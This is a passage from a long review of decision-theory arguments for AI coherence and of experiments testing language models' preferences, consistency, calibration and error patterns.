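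Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, assuming that strict preferences are transitive and that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and can either keep A or turn it down to choose between B and C. If it turned down A, the rule would forbid B, because B is worse than A, and the agent would have to take C although it prefers B. An agent that looks ahead avoids this by keeping A, since B and C are both worse. An agent can therefore avoid exploitation without complete preferences, but it needs to reason well and remember what it has turned down.

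This matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Tarsney, who shares Thornley's doubts, also cites the philosopher Adam Bales as a critic.

*Why not subagents* gives a reason to expect gaps in an agent's preferences to close anyway. Suppose an agent has Ruth's preferences, holds the egg, and accepts a trade only if it strictly prefers what it would get. A trader offers the album for the egg, and then the egg and a dollar for the album. The agent refuses the first swap, so it never gets the dollar. A designer who foresaw this could commit the agent in advance to accepting both swaps, and enough commitments of this kind would make its preferences complete. Thornley called the result "cool", but replied that it shows how a far-sighted designer can improve a short-sighted agent. It doesn't show that only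 expected utility maximisers avoid such losses. An agent that looked ahead would make both swaps without a commitment, since it prefers the egg and a dollar to the egg alone.

Thornley's argument refutes the claim that capable agents must, as a matter of mathematics, have complete preferences. It doesn't show whether training will leave gaps in those preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and deny that rationality consists in maximising expected utility. They argue that an agent can be rational without doing so, and that an agent can do so while having preferences that no good reason supports. They suggest building tools whose preferences are only locally coherent. A translation program, for instance, could rank ten versions of a letter consistently without its preferences determining whether a slightly better letter is worth a slightly worse poem. No single utility function would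 describe such a program, and its users wouldn't need one.

### What hard goals require

We can give up the axioms and still expect capable systems to resemble ideal agents in another way. Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, argues that to have useful superhuman abilities, a system must have some model of why certain actions lead to certain outcomes, and must choose its actions because of those outcomes. Otherwise it couldn't deal with new obstacles. For example, a courier who has only memorised a route will be stuck when a bridge closes, but one who knows the town and wants to reach an address can find another way.

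This is a stronger argument than the money-pump argument, because it concerns what a task requires and not how an agent's preferences fit together. But it doesn't show that the system has one lasting goal. A system might plan very well for its current goal and have a different goal in the next conversation. One could reply that such a system would be unstable, just as someone who ignored free money every Tuesday would regret it on Wednesday and try to change. That seems right for a person, who still wants money on Wednesday, but a system whose goals change with the context may have nothing to regret.

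Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved a theorem about the part of this argument that concerns world-models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, don't assume that an agent's preferences or credences satisfy any axioms, only that it is good at achieving goals. They make the following assumptions:

- *Environment*: it has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent can always see the current state, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
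- *Goals*: each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- *Agent*: it always responds in the same way to the same goal and history. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it falls short.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can work out the approximate probability of every transition in the environment. The agent must therefore have learned these probabilities in some form.

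The method is to give the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.2. The agent succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most k times in the next 100 pulls, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens more than k times. If k is 19, the door has a 54 per cent chance of opening more than k times, so an optimal agent presses blue. If k is 20, the door has a 56 per cent chance of opening at most k times, so the agent presses red. We can infer from where the agent switches that the probability is about 0.2, without knowing anything else about the door.

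If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.2, n = 201 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is about 0.042. It falls to about 0.004 if the agent can handle goals a hundred times as long. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must know the probability to within about 0.013 if it can handle goals of that length. But the bound is weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the first agent's estimate could be wrong by 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself, so the agent might not know that the event is possible.

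Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies only to goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal at every goal that depends only on what happens immediately after its first action, its behaviour may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

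The theorem also assumes an unusually forgiving environment, in which the agent can always get back to where it was. This excludes irreversible mistakes, such as the wrong choice between heaven and hell in Hutter's example. The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world-model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

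*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by allowing agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see the true state. The random agents must have a δ below 1/2. Otherwise an agent could choose between the red and blue buttons by tossing a coin, which would always give it at least half the best possible chance of success but reveal nothing about the door.

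Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. We could ask the agent to have the door either open on the next pull or stay shut for the next s pulls. The chance that it stays shut is about 0.21 for seven pulls (0.8⁷) and about 0.17 for eight, while the chance that it opens on the next pull is 0.2. An optimal agent therefore bets on the door staying shut when s is 7 and on its opening when s is 8. From this switch alone, we can infer that the probability of opening is between about 0.188 and 0.204.

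In the extension to hidden states, as Cifuentes acknowledges, an agent that can't see anything may achieve a goal without knowing it. Because the goals have no deadline, the agent can also do as well as possible by moving at random after its first action, so it only has to work out which button to press. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents were penalised for being slow. It does fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, since an agent that always observes the same thing can then be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

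The theorem assumes that an agent does well at a wide range of goals, and concludes that it has learned how its environment works. Its most important limitation for the question of correct reasoning is that the converse doesn't follow. A chess beginner can know all the rules and still play badly. Richens and colleagues mention that an agent might learn a world-model but make errors in planning, in which case their method could fail to detect what the agent knows.

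### Three trains

The theorem does connect an agent's behaviour to the truth, which coherence alone can't do. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. They also consider an agent that does well by the standards of its own world-model, whether or not that model is accurate. In that case, their method recovers the agent's model, including its errors.

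Suppose a travel program plans a journey on three trains. Each train is on time with probability 0.8, independently of the others, so the chance that all three are on time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The program fails to multiply and puts the chance at 0.8. This is a mistake of reasoning, but the program's credences are coherent because they would be correct if the three trains were always late together. No bookmaker could therefore construct a Dutch book against the program.

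The program will pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if all three trains are on time. At that price it loses an average of 28.8 cents per ticket, or $28.80 over a hundred journeys, which is far more than the circular agent lost in one round of its money pump. The program is already coherent, so making it more coherent wouldn't help. Training it on thousands of journeys would probably help, since the losses are large and regular. But it might still fail to multiply the probabilities when planning a kind of journey its training didn't include.

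## Do language models have the consistent preferences the theory requires?

The money-pump arguments suggest that systems become more coherent as they become more capable. Language models are well suited to testing this because a researcher can give the same model ten thousand choices, and its earlier answers won't affect later ones unless someone includes them in the prompt. Several groups have run such tests since 2025, and the results depend heavily on how they ask the questions.

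### From answers to a utility function

Researchers usually describe two outcomes to the model, such as saving 60 giant pandas and saving one person, and tell it to choose one by answering only "A" or "B". After collecting thousands of these answers, they look for utilities, one for each outcome, that account for the choices.

The standard tool is a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It supposes that each outcome i has an average utility μᵢ, and that its value in any single comparison varies randomly around that average with variance σᵢ². Whichever outcome has the higher value in that comparison wins, so

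P(i chosen over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. If two averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the better outcome wins 84 per cent of the time. If the averages differ by 2, it wins 98 per cent of the time. The researcher adjusts the averages and variances until the formula matches the recorded choices as closely as possible.

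A formula with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any set of known answers, so researchers set some pairs of outcomes aside and check whether the fitted utilities predict those choices too. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They asked about four groups of outcomes: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various political policies. Each group contained 136 to 168 outcomes, which makes at least 9,180 pairs, of which they held back 5 per cent. On average the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices, and the lowest figure for any model and group was 88.9 per cent.

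Some of those predictions were easy because, in three of the groups, the outcomes also differed in how many people or animals would be saved. The models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer, so a rule that only compared the numbers would get many pairs right. But the policies included no such numbers, and accuracy on them was still 92.1 per cent.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the method in *Utility Engineering* (2025), using 510 outcomes in 30 categories. They reported that models' choices were stable when repeated, mostly transitive and well described by a utility function, and that larger models showed all three properties more strongly. No developer had intended some of these preferences, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge with scale, roughly as the argument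 from capability to coherence predicts.

Their method can't test the completeness axiom, though, because the model has to answer "A" or "B". Ruth, who preferred neither the Fabergé egg nor her wedding album, would also have to name one, and the fit would treat her answer as a preference. A model could therefore get a perfect score even if its preferences had gaps.

### Making an outcome better

A utility function should also apply to outcomes that weren't on the original list. If a model chooses a good generator over a week's holiday, it should also choose an excellent generator over the same holiday. If it chooses the holiday over the excellent generator, but the excellent generator over the good one, its preferences are circular.

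Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built an experiment on this idea. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making ladders of seven rungs. They used GPT-5.5 to check that the rungs were in a sensible order, and kept 100 of 146 ladders. Each model they tested then chose between every rung and each of the same 30 outcomes, 20 times per pair, with the options in either order. Against any one of those outcomes, a model should never choose a better rung less often than a worse one. This gave 3,000 tests per model, each on a series of seven win rates (how often the model chose each rung over the outcome).

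Across 16 configurations of various models, an average of only 59.5 per cent of the series passed. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, but this accuracy didn't reliably carry over to comparisons with something else.

The test is so strict that a series fails if one rung wins 10 of its 20 comparisons and the next wins 9. If each of the six steps in a series had an independent 8 per cent chance of a dip, about 61 per cent of the series would pass. The average score is therefore compatible with preferences that mostly run in the expected direction. Ajayi and colleagues also found that knowing the rung helped to predict held-out choices for about 95 per cent of the ladders.

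In another respect the test is lenient, because a flat series passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but its win rates hardly changed from rung to rung, and only 58 per cent of its series showed a statistically significant trend. The pretraining-only version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1 per cent, although 87.4 per cent of its series showed a trend. A flat series can be rational, for example if the rival outcome is far better than anything on the ladder. But it also gives the model little opportunity to contradict itself, so a high score can reflect decisiveness as well as consistency.

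The scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models averaged 68 per cent on questions about life and species but only 40 per cent on religion and 38 per cent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. That may be right, but the evidence is limited, because only one ladder concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom.

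### Is it size or reasoning that helps?

Six of the models in this experiment ran both with and without reasoning, meaning that they either wrote out their thinking before answering or answered at once. The percentages of series that passed were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
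| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model beat the largest in both columns. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 60 per cent, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These results count against a simple link between size and coherence. They are weaker evidence about capability in general, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so size alone is a poor guide to what a model has learned. Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models a great deal and the others much less, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

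Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a more uniform benefit from reasoning when they tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately:

- *Completeness*: they asked for choices such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, with the options in both orders. The model could answer "Indifferent", but it failed if it declined to compare the options or if its answer changed with the order.
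- *Transitivity*: they asked about every pair in a set of three. One set consisted of telling a lie that saves someone's life, staying silent while the person dies, and telling a truth that results in the death.
- *Continuity*: they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of the $30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5. A consistent model switches to the gamble once and never switches back.
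- *Independence*: they checked whether a preference between two lotteries survived when they mixed both with the same third lottery.

Language models met the theory's requirements for consistent preferences more often when they reasoned before answering, regardless of their family or size. Models that answered without reasoning often failed even basic requirements, and Tak and colleagues decided not to estimate utility functions for them.

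For continuity and independence, however, the prompts told the model to maximise its money. The gamble's expected value is 10 + 20p dollars, where p is the chance of the $30, so it beats the certain $20 whenever p is above 0.5. A model that switches back and forth has miscalculated or ignored the instruction. Reasoning gives the model room to do the calculation, so the improvement on these two axioms is mostly evidence of better reasoning and only weak evidence of what the model prefers. It also supports the critics' point that an agent can't have coherent preferences over gambles without working out what the gambles are worth.

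In later experiments without that instruction, Qwen3-4B with reasoning still nearly always took the option with the higher expected value. But it needed less compensation for a long delay than for a short one, and it set lower prices for selling an object than for buying it. The second pattern creates another money pump, because an agent that sells a mug for $4 and buys it back for $5 loses a dollar each time.

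### The same options in a different prompt

Tak and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to answer as a frightened person would, and it then turned down almost every gamble, however favourable. Emotional prompts like this reduced its compliance with the axioms only modestly, so the frightened version may have been about as coherent as the calm one, but with a different utility function. The theory assigns each agent one utility function, and it isn't obvious whether the agent here is the model or the character in the prompt.

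Even the order of the options can matter. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as swerving to run over a squirrel or cheating strangers at cards. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. Each set of questions compared violations of seven moral principles, which makes 21 pairs. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, there were 12 sets per model and 60 altogether. Instead of collecting repeated answers, Wasson and colleagues read off the probability that the model gave to each answer, and compared these with three standards:

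- In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted the choices, in the sense that the model gave the higher-ranked wrong a probability of at least one half in every pair.
- In 8 sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, a single ranking fitted with probabilities of at least 90 per cent.
- In 13 sets, the probabilities were what one would get by drawing a ranking at random for each answer from some fixed mixture of rankings.

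The first result is better than it may look, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 two-way questions are transitive. A model that answered at random would pass about once in 416 sets. These models do have some kind of ordering, but it isn't stable. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked running over the squirrel as the worst of the seven wrongs, but as the second least bad when the options were reversed.

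Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both the first and the third standards. For three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. Suppose that with one order of presentation a model picks A as worse than B with probability 0.9, B as worse than C with probability 0.9, and A as worse than C with probability only 0.4. These preferences are circular. With the other order, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The averages are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.65, which give a consistent ranking from worst to best of A, B and C.

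Utility elicitation also averages answers over both orders of the options. Zhou and Ackerman asked each question in both orders, which prevents a tendency to answer "A" from distorting the utilities. Averaging can also hide this tendency, since a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent between the options. Some of the coherence in a fitted utility function may therefore come from the averaging.

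### Putting a price on incoherence

A model might pass the tests that researchers happen to choose and fail others. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by using representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. These theorems hold in both directions, so if a model's answers satisfy all of a theorem's conditions, no further test of the same answers can show them to be irrational in that theorem's sense. Andrews turns three such theorems into penalties, which are zero when the answers are coherent and grow as they become less so.

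The simplest penalty, based on Bruno de Finetti's theorem about Dutch books, is the largest profit that a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar of total stakes. The agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain loses 20 cents on two $1 tickets, so its penalty is 0.1.

Another penalty comes from the economist Sydney Afriat's work on consumer choice. Suppose a model has $12 to spend on apples and bread. When apples cost $1 and loaves $2, it buys 2 apples and 5 loaves. When the prices are swapped, it buys 5 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $9, so each choice implies that it prefers the basket it bought, and no sensible utility function fits both choices. The contradiction disappears if we count the other basket as affordable only when it costs less than 75 per cent of the budget, so the penalty is the remaining 0.25. Afriat's index is 1 minus this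 penalty, so a perfectly consistent model scores 1. In 2023 Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 averaged over 0.997. But their problems had only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which leaves less room for contradictions.

The third penalty, from a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, tests credences and utilities together. The model divides a budget among claims that pay out in different states of the world, and the test is whether one set of credences and one utility function could explain all its purchases. Andrews found no study that had tried this test on language models.

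Because a program can generate the problems and check the answers without human help, developers could also use the penalties in training. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role in each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. The proposal is still theoretical, and Andrews stresses that a coherent model could still have terrible beliefs and values. For example, the travel program that assigned a probability of 0.8 to all three trains being on time would receive no penalty.

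### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly, as people usually do for things they want. They asked their seven models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models then judged which entry was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

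This produced 8,400 comparisons. The judges chose a winner in only 3,865 of them, and the rest were ties. The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), so any real effect is probably small.

The result would have been the same if the judges couldn't recognise good work or the models couldn't vary their effort. To check for these possibilities, Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt. The last column gives the number of the 28 combinations of model and task that showed a reliable improvement.

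| Comparison | Win rate | Reliable improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Direct appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The appeals changed the work in ways a program could measure. They made incident reports about 66 words longer, for example, whereas a preferred outcome added fewer than 2 words. When success would have funded something harmful, the entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries written for no stated outcome.

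A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work, and a promise to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't change the result. On a set of coding problems, models solved 57.7 per cent when offered a preferred outcome, 59.5 per cent when offered a less preferred one and 57.3 per cent when offered nothing.

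Other work finds that models' stated preferences only partly predict their behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict play in the last round of several games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from actual play most consistently in the model's own monetary payoff. Slama and colleagues (2026), whose results Zhou and Ackerman summarise, found that models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

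### Why did the offers make no difference?

An agent that maximised expected utility would decide whether to make an extra effort by calculating

gain = P(the sponsor pays) × increase in the chance of winning × (u(outcome) − u(no outcome))

and comparing this with the cost of the effort. If effort costs a model nothing, it should do its best whenever the gain is above zero. It should then work as hard to save one giraffe as to save sixty people, and a win rate near 50 per cent is what the theory predicts. The fitted utilities don't show which outcomes the model ranks above nothing at all, because the Thurstonian method sets their average to zero and has no other zero point.

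The effect of the appeals for effort is harder for the theory to explain. They improved the models' work, so the models hadn't been doing their best before. But entries for preferred outcomes were no better than ordinary entries without an appeal, winning 48.6 per cent of the time. Either one of the three factors in the formula was close to zero for these models, or the formula doesn't describe how they decide how hard to work.

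The preferences may be real but have no influence on effort. A person can sincerely believe that one charity does more good than another without working any harder on its behalf. The donation advice and refusals that Slama and colleagues studied fit this explanation, because in those cases the model was choosing between outcomes or deciding whether to take part. The explanation also fits the finding that one ranking predicts so many answers.

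The ranking may instead be an artefact of forced choice. A model trained on human writing can consistently work out and give the answer a considerate person would give, without wanting either outcome. Tak and colleagues report a case in which Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. In its written reasoning, the model noted that it couldn't receive money and settled on "Indifferent", but it then answered $30. Anyone who recorded only the answer would have counted this as a preference for more money. High accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't rule out this explanation, since a good imitation of considerate people would also be predictable. The explanation fits the donation advice and refusals less well, unless models imitate considerate people there too.

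The models may also not have believed the offer. A prompt about a sponsor who will save 1,000 people if an essay wins a competition sounds made up, and Zhou and Ackerman didn't ask the models how likely they thought it was. If the first factor in the formula is zero, the gain is zero however strongly the model prefers the outcome. The harmful outcomes did affect the work, which is some evidence that the models believed the offers. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, which could lower the quality of the work whether or not the model believes in the sponsor.

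In the existing experiment, a model that cares about the outcome but doubts that the sponsor will donate behaves just like one that trusts the sponsor but doesn't care. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by making real donations, showing the models evidence of earlier payments and asking them for the probability that the next one will arrive.

Zhou and Ackerman are right to warn that a coherent ranking isn't evidence that a model will act on it elsewhere. Their stronger conclusion, that these preferences do not serve as incentives, assumes that the models took the offers seriously. They also left out the most capable models because of the cost. But the gap between the models' choices and their effort is already a problem for anyone who wants to use a fitted utility function to predict what a model will do. Savage's agent has a single utility function for all its acts, which covers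 putting more work into an essay as well as answering "A" or "B".

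## When a trained system decides badly, is its decision rule or its reasoning at fault?

An experimenter has to collect both a system's estimate and its choice to tell a bad decision rule from a bad estimate. Zhou and Ackerman didn't ask their models for estimates, but Barkan and colleagues collected both with their coding contracts. An agent that simply wants money should accept one of these contracts whenever it puts its chance of success above 0.5.

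### Nine contracts in a row

Each model received nine contracts, one after another. For each, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to write the program and was then told whether the program had passed its tests. All of this stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from its record.

The tasks came from two pools of Python problems, 271 that all the models in the original line-up had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Each model went once through all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts, so half of the contracts at each position were within its ability. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that knew its own abilities perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

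Every model overestimated its chances, even at the ninth contract and despite a warning in the prompt that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. But the models' choices mostly fitted their estimates. Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time and looked in each group for a cut-off in the estimates, above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. On this evidence, the models decided in a roughly rational way and did badly because their estimates were too high.

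Some models learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or choices, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved considerably, but the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than any of the Sonnets.

The models that improved had mostly become more cautious, and were hardly any better at telling which tasks they could do. Suppose a model can complete 50 of 100 contracts, and 35 of those are among the 50 it thinks it is most likely to complete. If it accepts every contract, it earns 50 − 50 = $0. If it raises its cut-off and accepts only its top 50, it earns 35 − 15 = $20, even though its ranking of the tasks hasn't changed.

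### Was the rule really sound?

The finding that the models chose rationally is weaker than it looks. Barkan and colleagues calculated a utility function for each model from the fact that an agent at its cut-off p should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If it has w dollars,

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

The equation guarantees the reported result that every model's utility rose with its wealth, as a rational agent's should. It makes each extra dollar worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the one before, and that ratio is positive for any cut-off p between 0 and 1. The useful evidence is how well the cut-offs predict decisions, but accurate predictions mean little for a model that accepts almost every offer, since a very low cut-off will fit it. The evidence is better for Sonnet 3.5, which came to decline about half of its offers.

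The calculated utilities also implied that every model was averse to risk. If the cut-off is 0.7 when the model has no money, and we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. Losing a dollar would be more than twice as bad as gaining one is good. Yet the models had instructions to maximise profit, which requires a cut-off of 0.5. They may weigh losses more heavily than gains, or a model that writes "70 per cent" may act as if its chance were 50 per cent because it treats its own stated numbers as inflated. Both explanations predict the same choices, but the first attributes the high cut-off to the model's values and the second to how it reports its beliefs.

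The answer format may also have helped the models look consistent. Each model wrote its estimate and then its decision on a single line, so it could choose a decision to fit the number it had just written, whether or not it would rely on that estimate elsewhere.

The overconfidence is harder to attribute to how the tasks were selected, because every model was also overconfident in a separate test on all 1,140 problems in the benchmark. With the selected tasks, a model could not have known at first that half would be too hard for it, so a high estimate on the first contract might have been a fair guess. In the full test, more capable Claude models were less overconfident, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

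Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning for both tests, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the problem before estimating its chances of success. They had no human results for comparison, and the newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now several releases old.

In a third experiment, ten models, some of which were allowed to reason, attempted 499 software repairs. They could use up to 70 commands on each repair and estimated their chances of success after every command. The models that reasoned were no better at estimating their chances than those that didn't. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their estimates rose even on tasks they later failed, though more slowly than on tasks they solved. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident.

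This rise in confidence is a reasoning mistake under any decision rule. A coherent agent can't expect its confidence to rise on average, because if it expected to be 80 per cent confident later, it should be 80 per cent confident now. Confidence that starts too low may still rise over hundreds of tasks, but the Sonnet models were overconfident at the start and became more confident.

### Working out the best button and pressing another

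The opposite fault is to reason correctly and then choose badly. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for it in a game with several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own unknown average. The model has 50 presses to get the highest total it can, so it must balance pressing the best button so far against trying others.

A standard method, called the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each button's average reward, and the bonus is larger for buttons with fewer presses. Suppose red has averaged 0.5 over ten presses and has a bonus of 0.4, while orange gave a reward of 0.3 on its only press and has a bonus of 1.2. Orange scores 1.5 and red scores 0.9, so the method selects orange.

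Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87 per cent of its written calculations. When the calculation was correct, it still pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of cases it chose the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried (the paper's introduction puts this at 64 per cent). Schmied and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap.

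This is less clearly a case of a faulty decision rule than it first appears, because a model can calculate an answer correctly without believing it. A student can likewise apply a formula correctly in an exam without trusting the answer enough to bet on it. The formula also isn't always the best guide in so short a game. With 20 buttons, the larger Gemma models lost less over 50 presses than the UCB method did, because trying every button uses up so much of the game.

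The models did explore too little, though. With ten buttons, the two larger models never pressed about a third of them, and the smallest never pressed 60 per cent. When the experimenters had every button pressed once at the start, the 27B model came close to the UCB method's results, so it could use information about the buttons well enough but didn't gather it on its own.

The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, pressed a button up to 96 per cent of the time if the history in its prompt repeated that button many times, even when the reward was poor. This copying is neither a bad estimate nor a bad rule for using one. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the model learned it when it was trained to predict text.

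Schmied and colleagues trained the small model further by rewarding it for the results of its own reasoning and choices, and it then tried more of the buttons. An extra reward for each new button raised the share it tried from about 50 to 70 per cent. This suggests that at least part of the gap is a habit that the right rewards can change. Schmied and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly but didn't test any.

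These results don't contradict the contract experiment, because a model may follow its own estimates in that experiment but not in the button task. In the contract experiment, the model made its choice a few words after writing down a number. In the button task, up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) of calculation came before the choice, and the calculation often favoured an untried button over a familiar one that had given good rewards.

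### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Researchers can also study errors without asking a model for its estimates, by giving it the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether advanced systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

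Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but all of it is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Error-incoherence is unrelated to coherence in the sense of Savage's axioms.

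Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models were tested on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This doesn't seem to be only because harder questions take longer. Among answers to the same question, the longer half also had a larger share of variance than the shorter half, with about the same accuracy.

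Among the Qwen3 models, which go up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the remaining error on easy questions, but its share on the hardest questions stayed the same or rose, though this last trend was noisy.

The most informative test of whether the decision rule or the reasoning is at fault used a task with a known goal. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

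Averaging several attempts reduces variance but does not change bias. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, variance makes up 80 per cent of the error. Averaging 4 independent attempts reduces the variance to 1 and its share of the error to 50 per cent, and averaging 16 reduces them to 0.25 and 20 per cent. Tests with o4-mini followed this pattern. An agent usually can't average over several attempts once it has deleted a file or sent a payment.

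### A wrong goal or a wrong belief?

Hägele and colleagues' measure can't separate a wrong goal from a wrong belief, although they summarise their finding by contrasting incoherence with "systematic misalignment", which suggests that consistent errors come from a wrong goal. Levine's pizza drone has a harmless goal but a faulty map, so it would deliver to the same highway every time, and all of its error would be bias. The overconfident contractor that estimates a 0.3 chance as 0.7 accepts every time, so its error is all bias too.

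The paper further divides bias into two parts. The first is the difference between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the second is the difference between that objective and what the designers wanted. The first part would include the effects of a false belief and of any goal of its own that the model had picked up. To tell a false belief from such a goal, researchers would need to change the model's information and see whether its behaviour changed. The drone, for example, would stop delivering to the highway if someone corrected its map.

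Variance is no more reliable as a sign of bad reasoning. A player of Matching Pennies who chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability is following the best available strategy, but the measure would count the choices as pure variance. A broken program that answered "C" to every question would have no variance.

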